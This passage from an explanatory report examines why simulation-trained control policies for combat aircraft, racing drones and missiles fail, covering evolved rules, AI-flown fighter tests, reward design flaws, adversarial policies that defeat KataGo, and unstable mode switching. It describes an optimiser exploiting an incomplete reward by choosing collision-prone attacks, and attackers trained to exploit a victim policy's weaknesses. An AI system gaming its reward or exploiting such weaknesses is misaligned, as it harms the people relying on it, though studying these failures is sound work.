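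The designers used evolutionary search instead of setting all the numbers by hand. The textbook version of this method represents the boundaries and rule outputs as a string of numbers and starts with a few hundred random strings. It scores each string in simulated fights, discards the worst, and produces new ones by mixing the survivors and making small random changes. After many generations, the scores stop improving.

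An engineer can read the result as sentences such as "if the enemy is close and pointing at us, turn away". But if the search has set the outer boundary of "close" at 13.7 kilometres, the only justification is that strings with this number scored well in the simulator. The RAF board could criticise the Patriot's missile criteria because they rested on a judgment about which threats to include. A reviewer can find the number in an evolved rule just as easily, but has no such judgment to examine. Several rules also act at once, so an engineer can rarely predict the manoeuvre from reading one of them.

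### A commander over several policies

Another way to divide the problem is to train one policy to select a tactic and others to fly it. In the two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues trained a fight policy and an escape policy for each of two aircraft types, then froze their weights. Next they trained a "commander", a policy that observes the nearest aircraft and assigns each friendly aircraft either to escape or to attack a particular enemy. A command lasts about ten steps unless an important event, such as the loss of an aircraft, ends it sooner.

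This arrangement probably helps partly because of how future rewards are discounted. If the factor of 0.95 applies once per command instead of once per step, a future reward takes up to 14 seconds to lose half its weight. The commander's training can therefore give weight to consequences that barely count in training the policies below it.

In 1,000 simulated fights of three against three, the best version won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. A version that observed three enemies instead of two won 48.2 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the harder task. The opponents had the same ammunition but no commander, and chose at random whether to fight or flee, fighting about three-quarters of the time. Against opponents that always fought, the win rate fell to nearly 50 per cent.

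The three-dimensional study used a more realistic flight model and gave the commander three tactics, engage, attack and defend. Selmonaj and colleagues compared it with a single network that had to do everything:

| Fight | Commander: wins / losses | Single network: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% / 7% | 0% / 98% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% / 9% | 0% / 95% |
| 10 against 10 | 83% / 11% | 0% / 94% |

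The single network was also trained without the curriculum and league play, so the table measures the benefit of the whole training scheme and cannot isolate that of the commander. The opponents again picked their tactics at random, this time choosing to attack 70 per cent of the time. Even so, a commander trained only in fights of three against three did nearly as well with ten aircraft on each side.

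A hierarchy makes it easier to see which tactic was active at each moment, because a log can show it. In the fights of ten against ten, the commander selected attack 72 per cent of the time, but the log does not show why. The three-dimensional study leaves to later work the question of which distances and angles lead to which tactic. In the two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues found it hard to explain differences between commanders, because the results depended on the particular fight and on what the lower policies did between commands.

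The names of the tactics can also mislead. Replays from the two-dimensional study showed aircraft fleeing while the fight policy was in control, especially when they greatly outnumbered the enemy. The researchers suspect that the policy had too little training in such one-sided fights. An investigator who read "fight" in the log would know which command was given but would wrongly assume that the aircraft was fighting.

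Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, reversed the arrangement by putting handwritten logic at the top. A behaviour tree, which works much like the decision tree for the missile battery, handles collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. Only the branch for engaging an enemy uses a trained policy, which outputs a heading and speed and holds them for roughly five seconds. The researchers report that this kept the system inspectable. Anyone can see when the tree hands control to the policy, but the policy's manoeuvres remain as hard to explain as before.

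The simulated fights were beyond visual range, with aircraft using radar and missiles tens of kilometres apart. The two friendly aircraft shared a reward, because individual rewards had led them to pursue conflicting goals in informal trials. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is encouraging, but the pilots judged by eye, all the aircraft stayed at one altitude, and the opponents followed fixed rules.

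Demonstrations can replace rewards in training when people know how to fly a manoeuvre but not how to score it. Dantas and colleagues trained networks on 30 simulator recordings of one pilot's diving attack on a ground target. The best network reproduced 97 per cent of the variation in the pilot's control inputs when it received speeds and accelerations, but 67 per cent when it received only the basic instrument readings.

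### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

The score is weak evidence of how the programs would perform in real combat because the contest gave them the opponent's exact position and motion at all times, which no real sensor can provide. Heron's program used this information effectively in head-on gun attacks. If two jets approach each other at 400 metres per second and a gun reaches 900 metres, the shooter has just over two seconds to aim, fire and avoid a collision. Air forces forbid such attacks in training because the jets could collide, but in simulation a collision endangers nobody. According to Defense News,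 the programs had not yet been trained to obey combat training rules or to avoid breaking the aircraft. Designers can discourage head-on attacks through the reward, as the three-dimensional study did by giving the largest reward for kills from behind.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme next put such software into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, when programs from four developers flew the jet against simulated opponents. The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Such differences make up the simulation gap, and DARPA needed test flights because it expected some.

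In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the Air Force's account. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the software but never had to during the dogfights.

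Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots also switched between different programs in the air. The clean record therefore covers a changing set of programs and is weaker evidence about any one of them. Accounts of the number of flights differ. Defense News reports 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 before the dogfights began.

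The Air Force and DARPA declined to say how often the X-62A won, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives classification as the reason. The same article reports that the programs had trained through "billions" of simulations and that developers added the limits against overstressing the aircraft before the live flights. Outsiders can conclude that trained software flew a fighter through close manoeuvres without a reported emergency, but they cannot tell whether it fought well. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed aircraft. The flight demonstrated his confidence in the software but did not show outsiders how well the software fights.

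### Centaur on the Gripen E

In a European project to test software for combat beyond visual range, Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the opponent on the third flight was a Gripen D with a human crew. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs switched off the command and targeting data that an early-warning aircraft supplied to both sides. Centaur steered the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles, so a person kept one of the two critical functions.

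Most information about Centaur's ability comes from its makers. Helsing (2025) states that it trained Centaur through self-play, that the program gains decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours, and that it already offers "human-level capabilities". The company published no score or test to support the last claim. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and executive at Saab, which makes the Gripen, told reporters that a human pilot could no longer be sure of beating an opponent supported by AI. Neither company has released the results of the runs without command data, which would show how much Centaur depends on that data.

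A Helsing executive said that by its third flight Centaur had about 50 "pilot years" of experience. That is 438,000 hours if it means continuous flying, or 10,000 if a pilot flies 200 hours a year. The program gained this experience within hours, far faster than a human pilot could, but all of it came from the same simulator. More training there improves a policy's performance under the simulator's assumptions but does not correct any that are wrong.

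### Flights in 2026

In April 2026 the X-62A, flown by AI software, completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software used live data from an infrared sensor under the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin, whose Skunk Works division made the software, earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the Air Force revealed the flights only in August.

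The change of sensor matters more than the number of intercepts, because an infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not measure its distance directly. The software therefore had much poorer information than the AlphaDogfight programs received. But flying into position behind or beside a training jet is easier than defeating an opponent that fights back. Neither article explains how Lockheed Martin produced the software, so the flights are not clear evidence about reinforcement learning. A parallel series of tests examined rules that stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding set limits.

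By July, AI software was also flying a standard F-16 that engineers had converted at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) explains that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can return to manual control with a switch. The agency plans to fly several of these aircraft together to test combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

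Saab has since flown its own software in a Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, relays the company's announcement that the software controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab describes this ability as "validated under real flight conditions", but doesn't give the number of flights, the opponent or the results. The phrase could mean that the software won its engagements, or only that it flew the aircraft as intended.

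## How simulation-trained systems fail outside their training

Unlike the developers of combat policies, drone-racing teams have published win counts, training settings and causes of crashes. Their software learns to fly in a simulator and then controls a real aircraft. Arms companies take an interest in the sport. The Drone Champions League, which organises races, announced that the American weapons maker Anduril would host an autonomous contest in November 2026, with prizes including a direct route to a job interview at the company.

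Policies fail outside the simulator for three main reasons. The simulator may be inaccurate, the reward may omit something the designers care about, or an opponent may create a situation that never arose in training.

### How a policy comes to depend on a simulator's errors

An optimiser fits a policy to whatever the simulator calculates, including its mistakes. In a simulator of the ship's gun, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × K, so the best gain is K = 10, which removes any error in one step. Suppose the real gun has a delay that the simulator omits, so that each command uses the error from one update earlier. With K = 10, each new error is then the present error minus the previous one. If both are 3 degrees at the start, the following errors are 0, −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3 degrees, and the barrel keeps repeating this swing indefinitely.

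An engineer can find this fault on paper because the gun has only one gain. A trained policy may have thousands of weights, and none of them corresponds to "the assumed delay". Small delays also matter more at high speed. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in 2025 reached 28 metres per second. At that speed it travelled about 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds, and the gates it had to fly through were 1.5 metres wide.

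A policy can also come to depend on good sensors. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a trained drone-racing policy that beat three human champions while external cameras gave it almost perfect position data. It flew a shorter path than the pilots and passed closer to the edges of the gates. Passing that close saves time when the position data is accurate, but it would probably cause a collision if the drone had to estimate its position from a blurred onboard image.

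### Swift and its learned corrections

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues presented Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions using only onboard sensors and computing. A Kalman filter estimates the drone's position, and a small network converts the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The first stage of training took 50 minutes.

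That policy flew poorly on the real drone. The simulated aerodynamics were too simple, and at high speed the blurred camera images made the position estimate drift. The researchers corrected the simulator in four steps:

1. The policy flew the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position.
2. A program compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own position estimates. The differences are called residuals.
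3. The researchers added models of these residuals to the simulator. To correct the drone's acceleration, for example, the program looked up the five most similar moments in the recording.
4. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

Kaufmann and colleagues then tested Swift and three alternatives in simulations with more realistic aerodynamics, more realistic position errors, or both. Swift finished every time, while none of the alternatives completed a lap, including a conventional controller that had set the fastest time under ideal conditions. The comparison was uneven because only Swift had used real flight data. The alternatives got further round the track when the researchers gave them the same data on position errors, but they still did not finish reliably.

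In real three-lap races, Swift won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Of its 10 losses in 25 races, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower.

The corrections covered only the conditions during those 50 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if different lighting changes how the track looks, and they had not trained it to recover after a crash. Recording a second set of residuals and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so more data from the same track would have added little. Weapon designers have a harder task, because they cannot set up measuring cameras around enemy territory and make practice flights there.

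### Randomised simulation

Another remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws its physical constants afresh for each training flight. If φ stands for one such set of constants, including drag and motor delay, the optimiser maximises the average over all the draws:

E_φ[ E[Σ γᵗ × rₜ | φ] ]

In the gun example, suppose half the simulated runs include the missing delay. A gain of 10 then scores badly in those runs, while a gain of 2.5 brings the barrel to rest with or without the delay. The lower gain is slower, leaving three-quarters of the error after the first update when there is no delay.

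Bahnam and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used this method for MonoRace, the system that won in Abu Dhabi. Its control network has three layers of only 64 units each and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. For most of their networks, the researchers varied nearly all the simulator's constants by 40 or 50 per cent. In the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable.

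Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks and found the same conflict between speed and safety as in the gun example. The most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, while the faster one that won the main time trial succeeded in 5 of 7. They also flew each network 100 times in a randomised simulator. It predicted real completion times closely but predicted crash rates, which matter more for a weapon's safety, much less accurately, mainly because it did not properly model errors in the position estimates.

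Both crashes of the network that won the time trial began when hard turns and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 g. Its readings became erratic, and the Kalman filter lost track of the drone. The researchers added a written rule that compares the measured acceleration with the value predicted by the simulator's equations. If the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter uses the prediction. All three flights with the rule succeeded, although a drone that fails half the time would have a one in eight chance of the same result. The rule treats any large difference as a faulty measurement. If a propeller were damaged, the sensor could be right and the equations wrong, and the rule would make the estimate worse.

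Other crashes came from a camera cable that bent under acceleration and touched nearby electronics. Over ten flights, the interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images, and two of those flights ended in crashes. Randomisation could not have prepared the policy for this, because it varies constants in the simulator's existing equations, and none of them described a loose cable. The drone still completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the vision software discarded positions that did not fit the filter's prediction.

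Randomisation seems to have worked much better for MonoRace, the Delft drone, than in the tests of Swift, where a policy trained with it was among the alternatives that could not finish a lap. The two results are compatible because Kaufmann and colleagues tested their own version in simulation, while MonoRace combined wide randomisation with a position estimator designed to withstand bad data. Neither study shows that one remedy is better in general.

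Success can also depend on the surroundings. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), one network flew a drone through three indoor obstacle courses. It reached the goal in 5 of 5 flights among simple poles, but in 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights on the courses with plants, screens and towers of blocks. Performance had declined similarly with such objects in simulation, so testers had some warning. With so few flights, the differences between the courses could also be due to chance. The drone succeeded in 82 per cent of all flights, and if that were its true success rate on every course, it would still complete five flights in a row more than a third of the time.

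### Racing results in 2025 and 2026

MonoRace beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025. None of the three pilots has a finishing time in the heats against it, and neither side has one in the final, which makes the win less decisive. MonoRace was still clearly faster, with heats of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the pilots' recorded times in other heats were all above 19 seconds. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace had no software for detecting other aircraft, so it flew into another team's drone and finished third.

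A human pilot won the next contest, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Minchan Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, by five heats to four. Kim often let the drone take the lead early in the contest, flew cleanly behind it and took advantage when it crashed. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reports that TII Racing's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, but lost the deciding heat when it hit a gate and could not recover.

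Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect a drone's camera, and that disturbances from another drone nearby can disrupt its sensors until it loses control. The team had trained with simulated disturbances, but she said that in a real race "you only discover the problems after the flight". On the same day, four autonomous drones raced together. Two clipped gates almost at once, a third flew off course, and only one finished.

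Nine heats are too few to show whether Kim or the drone was better, but how the drones lost is more informative. Swift and the TII drone both lost races much more through collisions than through lack of speed. A policy can fly a drone faster than a human pilot and still be less able than the pilot to continue after something goes wrong.

### A reward with a missing cost

A perfect simulator would not help if the reward differed from what the designers intended. Suppose they want a combat policy to fly behind an opponent before firing. They give 10 points for destroying the opponent and −10 for being shot down, but forget to penalise collisions. The policy can choose between two manoeuvres:

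| Outcome | Head-on pass | Turn behind the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent destroyed | 65% | 50% |
| Own aircraft shot down | 15% | 10% |
| Collision | 20% | 0% |
| Neither aircraft lost | 0% | 40% |
| Expected reward without a collision penalty | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected reward with a collision penalty of 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With the incomplete reward, the head-on pass averages 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 points and the safe turn averages 5 − 1 = 4. The optimiser therefore selects the pass, even though the pass loses 35 per cent of the aircraft that try it, compared with 10 per cent for the turn. The optimiser has worked correctly, and nothing in the training record would look like a fault. The winning program in the AlphaDogfight Trials also used head-on attacks.

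Adding the missing penalty solves the problem only if the penalty is large enough. In this example, the head-on pass still scores higher than the safe turn with any penalty below 5 points. An inaccurate simulator can also make an adequate penalty ineffective. Suppose the designers choose 8 points, but the simulator treats half of the collisions as harmless near misses. The pass then earns 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.2 points in training, which is still more than the safe turn earns. With the true collision rate, it would earn 5 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.4 points, which is less than the safe turn earns.

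Swift is a real case of a reward that differed from its users' aim. They wanted to win races, but the reward was for progress towards the next gate, with smaller terms for smooth commands and keeping the gate in view, and a penalty for crashing. None of these terms depended on the opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that Swift therefore always flew for the fastest expected time, which may mean taking too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. Human pilots slowed down once they had a clear lead. A better reward alone could not have fixed this, because the policy's observations did not include the other drone.

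In informal air combat simulations by Dantas and colleagues, each fighter earned points for getting closer to an opponent or gaining a better angle on it. The fighters left their formation uncovered, which led the team to adopt a shared reward.

Designers often add intermediate rewards to help a policy early in training, and each one builds in an assumption. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that rewarding a racing drone for looking towards the gates introduces a human bias. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) tested a sparser reward tied to competition between drones. Neither this method nor the one it was compared with produced collisions in simulation, but there were some in real flights. The competitive policy had fewer of them, and its real speed was closer to its simulated speed. In three real races between policies trained by different methods, it won two and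 drew the third because the drones collided. A reward for winning does not rule out dangerous manoeuvres if a collision is penalised no more than a draw.

### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

In self-play, a policy meets only the situations that it and its copies create, but another player can create different ones. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies, which are trained solely to beat one particular victim. Their victims were simulated robots. The attacker could not alter the victim's sensors or software and could only move its own body in the same arena. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an attacker in such settings can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

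Those robots were not especially skilled, so Wang and colleagues chose a much stronger target, KataGo, then the best publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo had trained by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. It searches possible continuations before each move, and when it searches 4,096 positions per move, it plays much better than any human.

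Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They updated the attacker's weights using only its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

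The researchers then added a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this protected version. Using 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, the researchers trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the protected version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. It won 97.3 per cent against the unprotected version. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a home computer.

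The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs, so a ranking by strength cannot predict the result of a particular match. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A combat policy's critic, which estimates how well a fight is going, could be wrong in the same way.

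### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the retrained program. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they trained an attacker, then trained KataGo against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but ring attacks beat that too. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed against several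 versions.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, same defence continued | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, same defence continued | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
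| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

With the defences, attackers won less often and usually needed more computation when KataGo searched further. But attacking still took less computation than defending. A new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the version from the nine rounds when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, after using less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program. Another attacker found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

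These results date from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical. Tseng and colleagues were less optimistic because the program handled the rings it had seen but did not generalise well to slightly different ones. Human players find all of these rings about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weaknesses rarely exposes them.

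### Average performance and the worst case

A policy with a high win rate in testing can still lose in rare situations, and an enemy needs to find only one of them. Suppose a combat policy wins from every starting position except one in 10,000. Testers who run 1,000 fights from random positions have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no defeats. But an enemy who runs 50,000 simulated fights against a copy of the policy has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one losing position, and can then try to recreate it in every battle. An optimisation algorithm could find one sooner by building on attacks that nearly succeed.

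Long public use does not replace such a search. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. An enemy at war has a strong reason to look for similar weaknesses in a weapon and may have the means. To run a policy on chosen inputs, the enemy needs a working copy but does not need to understand its weights. Captured drones can supply that copy if their software is not encrypted, as Ukrainian officials said of the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

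Secrecy gives only partial protection, as with the patterns that fool image recognisers. The attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack by studying the recorded games, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against one highly ranked KataGo program.

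Such attacks may be harder in a fight between aircraft than in Go, because wind and sensor noise prevent an enemy from repeating a fight exactly, and the enemy may lose an aircraft in each failed attempt. However, the ring attack did not depend on exact repetition, since it was a general plan that a person could adapt to each game. The Go program under attack also saw the whole board without error and could search ahead, advantages that a combat policy often lacks. The percentages from the two studies do not carry over to weapons, because neither study tested one.

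### Human pilots and fast retraining

Defenders of trained policies can reply that human pilots also fail in unfamiliar situations, and drone racing results partly support them. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a professional and an intermediate pilot flew faster than the autonomous systems of the time but failed more often. When the researchers moved the gates during the flight, a human pilot did slightly worse than their system. None of MonoRace's three human opponents recorded a time against it.

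People nevertheless recover from some failures that defeat a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that pilots can crash at full speed and continue if the drone still works, and that they cope well with changes in lighting. Pilots also differ, so an enemy who finds one pilot's weakness has not necessarily found everyone's, whereas drones with identical weights share any weakness until somebody changes the software.

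Retraining can be quick. The second stage of Swift's training had a fifth as many steps as the first, which suggests about ten minutes of computing, much less than the week the human pilots practiced on the same track. Retraining also worked against KataGo's original attacker. If engineers know what went wrong and can reproduce it in a simulator, the speed of retraining is a real advantage over training people.

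Computing time is often the smallest part of correcting a failure. Engineers first have to learn that the failure occurred and find its cause, and the recordings may be lost if a weapon crashes behind enemy lines. At Abu Dhabi, Bahnam and colleagues could examine flight logs after each crash, and they dealt with the overloaded accelerometer by adding a rule to the position estimator rather than training a new policy. Retraining in the old simulator would not have revealed that fault.

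Retraining also helps the enemy find the next attack if the new version generalises no better than the Go program KataGo did. The enemy can build on the previous attack, while the defender has to retest the changed policy, even in situations where the old one worked. KataGo trained on many examples of the ring attack and still lost to new variants, although a human amateur can learn to avoid the attack from a short explanation.

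## Failures from interacting components and opposing machines

Correcting one part of a weapon does not always make the whole weapon safer. At Dhahran, the Patriot's range gate was in the wrong place because programmers had improved some of its time calculations but not others. Parts can also fail together even when each one does what its designers specified.

### Two stable modes and a bad switching rule

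Let x and y be two errors that a missile's autopilot has to reduce to zero. The autopilot has two modes, in which the errors change at these rates:

Mode 1: dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y

Mode 2: dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

The coefficients form the matrices [−1, 10; −100, −1] and [−1, 100; −10, −1], which come from TU Delft's lecture slides *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6j, where j is the square root of −1. The real part, −1, makes the errors shrink in proportion to e^(−t), and the imaginary part makes the point (x, y) circle zero at 31.6 radians per second, or about once every 0.2 seconds. In either mode alone, the errors lose about 18 per cent of their size on each circuit and shrink towards zero.

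However, the point follows a shrinking ellipse that is √10 (about 3.16) times as tall as it is wide in mode 1, and √10 times as wide as it is tall in mode 2. An error that starts at (1, 0) in mode 1 therefore grows from 1 to about 3 before it shrinks.

Now let the autopilot use mode 1 whenever x and y have opposite signs and mode 2 whenever they have the same sign. Starting from (1, 0), each quarter of a circuit takes 0.05 seconds:

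1. Mode 1 takes the point down its tall ellipse to (0, −3.0).
2. The signs now match, so mode 2 takes over and moves the point along its wide ellipse to (−9.1, 0).
3. Mode 1 returns and takes the point up to (0, 27).
4. Mode 2 takes it across to (82, 0).

In a fifth of a second, the error grows to 82 times its original size. With the opposite switching rule, it would shrink to less than 1 per cent in the same time. Both rules use the same two modes, so the fault lies entirely in when the software switches between them.

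A real missile may change mode when it leaves the launcher, when its seeker finds the target or when an enemy jams a sensor. Engineers can test two modes separately and correctly approve both, but switching between them can still be dangerous if the switch depends on the same errors that the modes correct, because each change of mode then affects when the next one happens. The fins would reach their limits long before the error had grown 82-fold, and the missile could go out of control even though every component was working.

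One remedy is to make the software stay in each mode for a minimum time, which *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) calls a dwell time. In the example, after t seconds in either mode, the error is at most √10 × e^(−t) times its starting size, so a minimum of 1.2 seconds guarantees that the error shrinks between switches. But a missile closing at 1,000 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time, and near the target it may have to change mode sooner.

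*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a stability condition that does not require a fixed waiting time. Each mode has a quantity, similar to energy, that falls while the mode is active. The system is stable if, whenever a mode resumes, its quantity is no higher than when the mode last ended. For mode 1, 10x² + y² is a suitable quantity. In the example, it is 9 when mode 1 first ends and about 820 when mode 1 resumes, so the switching rule does not meet the condition.

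Neither remedy helps engineers who cannot control when the switches happen. For a system with only two variables, they can prove stability by checking each mode alone and every repeating pattern of switches. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) proves that these checks are not enough in general, because a system with more variables can be stable under every repeating pattern and still be unstable under a sequence that never repeats. An enemy's jamming need not follow a repeating pattern.

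### Counting a weapon's states

A fairly simple armed drone might have six modes: launch, cruise, search, track, attack and return. Each of its three sensors can be working, degraded or failed, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Its recogniser has eight target classes, and its radio link can be good, intermittent or lost. The drone therefore has 6 × 27 × 8 × 3 = 3,888 states.

A reviewer who spent a minute on each of the 3,888 states would finish in 65 hours. But failures often depend on what came before. The autopilot's error grew because of the order of its modes, and the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 fired because an officer made a launcher ready while the battery was in automatic mode. Reviewing every ordered pair of states, about 15 million in all, would take 29 years at the same pace. There are 59 billion sequences of three, and a computer that simulated a thousand of them per second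 would need nearly two years to cover only one set of speeds, distances and weather.

Many of these sequences are impossible, and designers can reduce the number further by keeping components separate. If the modes, sensors, classes and link could not affect one another, 6 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 26 separate checks would be enough. This saving depends on the components being independent, and the list of states may also be incomplete. Scharre (2016), then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes such an omission in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

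Ordinary programming mistakes add to the problem. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size he gives for the F-35 fighter's software, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines to zero, but Scharre considers its labour-intensive method unworkable for programs many times longer.

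### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and argued that two properties make a system prone to them. Its interactions are complex, so parts that seem unconnected affect each other in ways operators cannot see. It is also tightly coupled, with no slack between its parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

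Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipe closed, and a repair tag covered the light that showed its position. The reactor shut itself down but still produced heat. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was ordinary, and the plant could probably have survived any one of them.

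Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons and added a measure he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon can do from the start of a failure until a person corrects it. He compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and therefore make the same identification error. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy loitering munition searches for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles and no radio link could repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other drone with the same software.

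Scharre also treats the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. The term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, because interference, a forgotten mode setting and a nearby jet are the kind of combination Perrow had in mind. Before the Tornado was shot down, exercises had shown that the identification system performed badly, and Scharre considers both that failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable.

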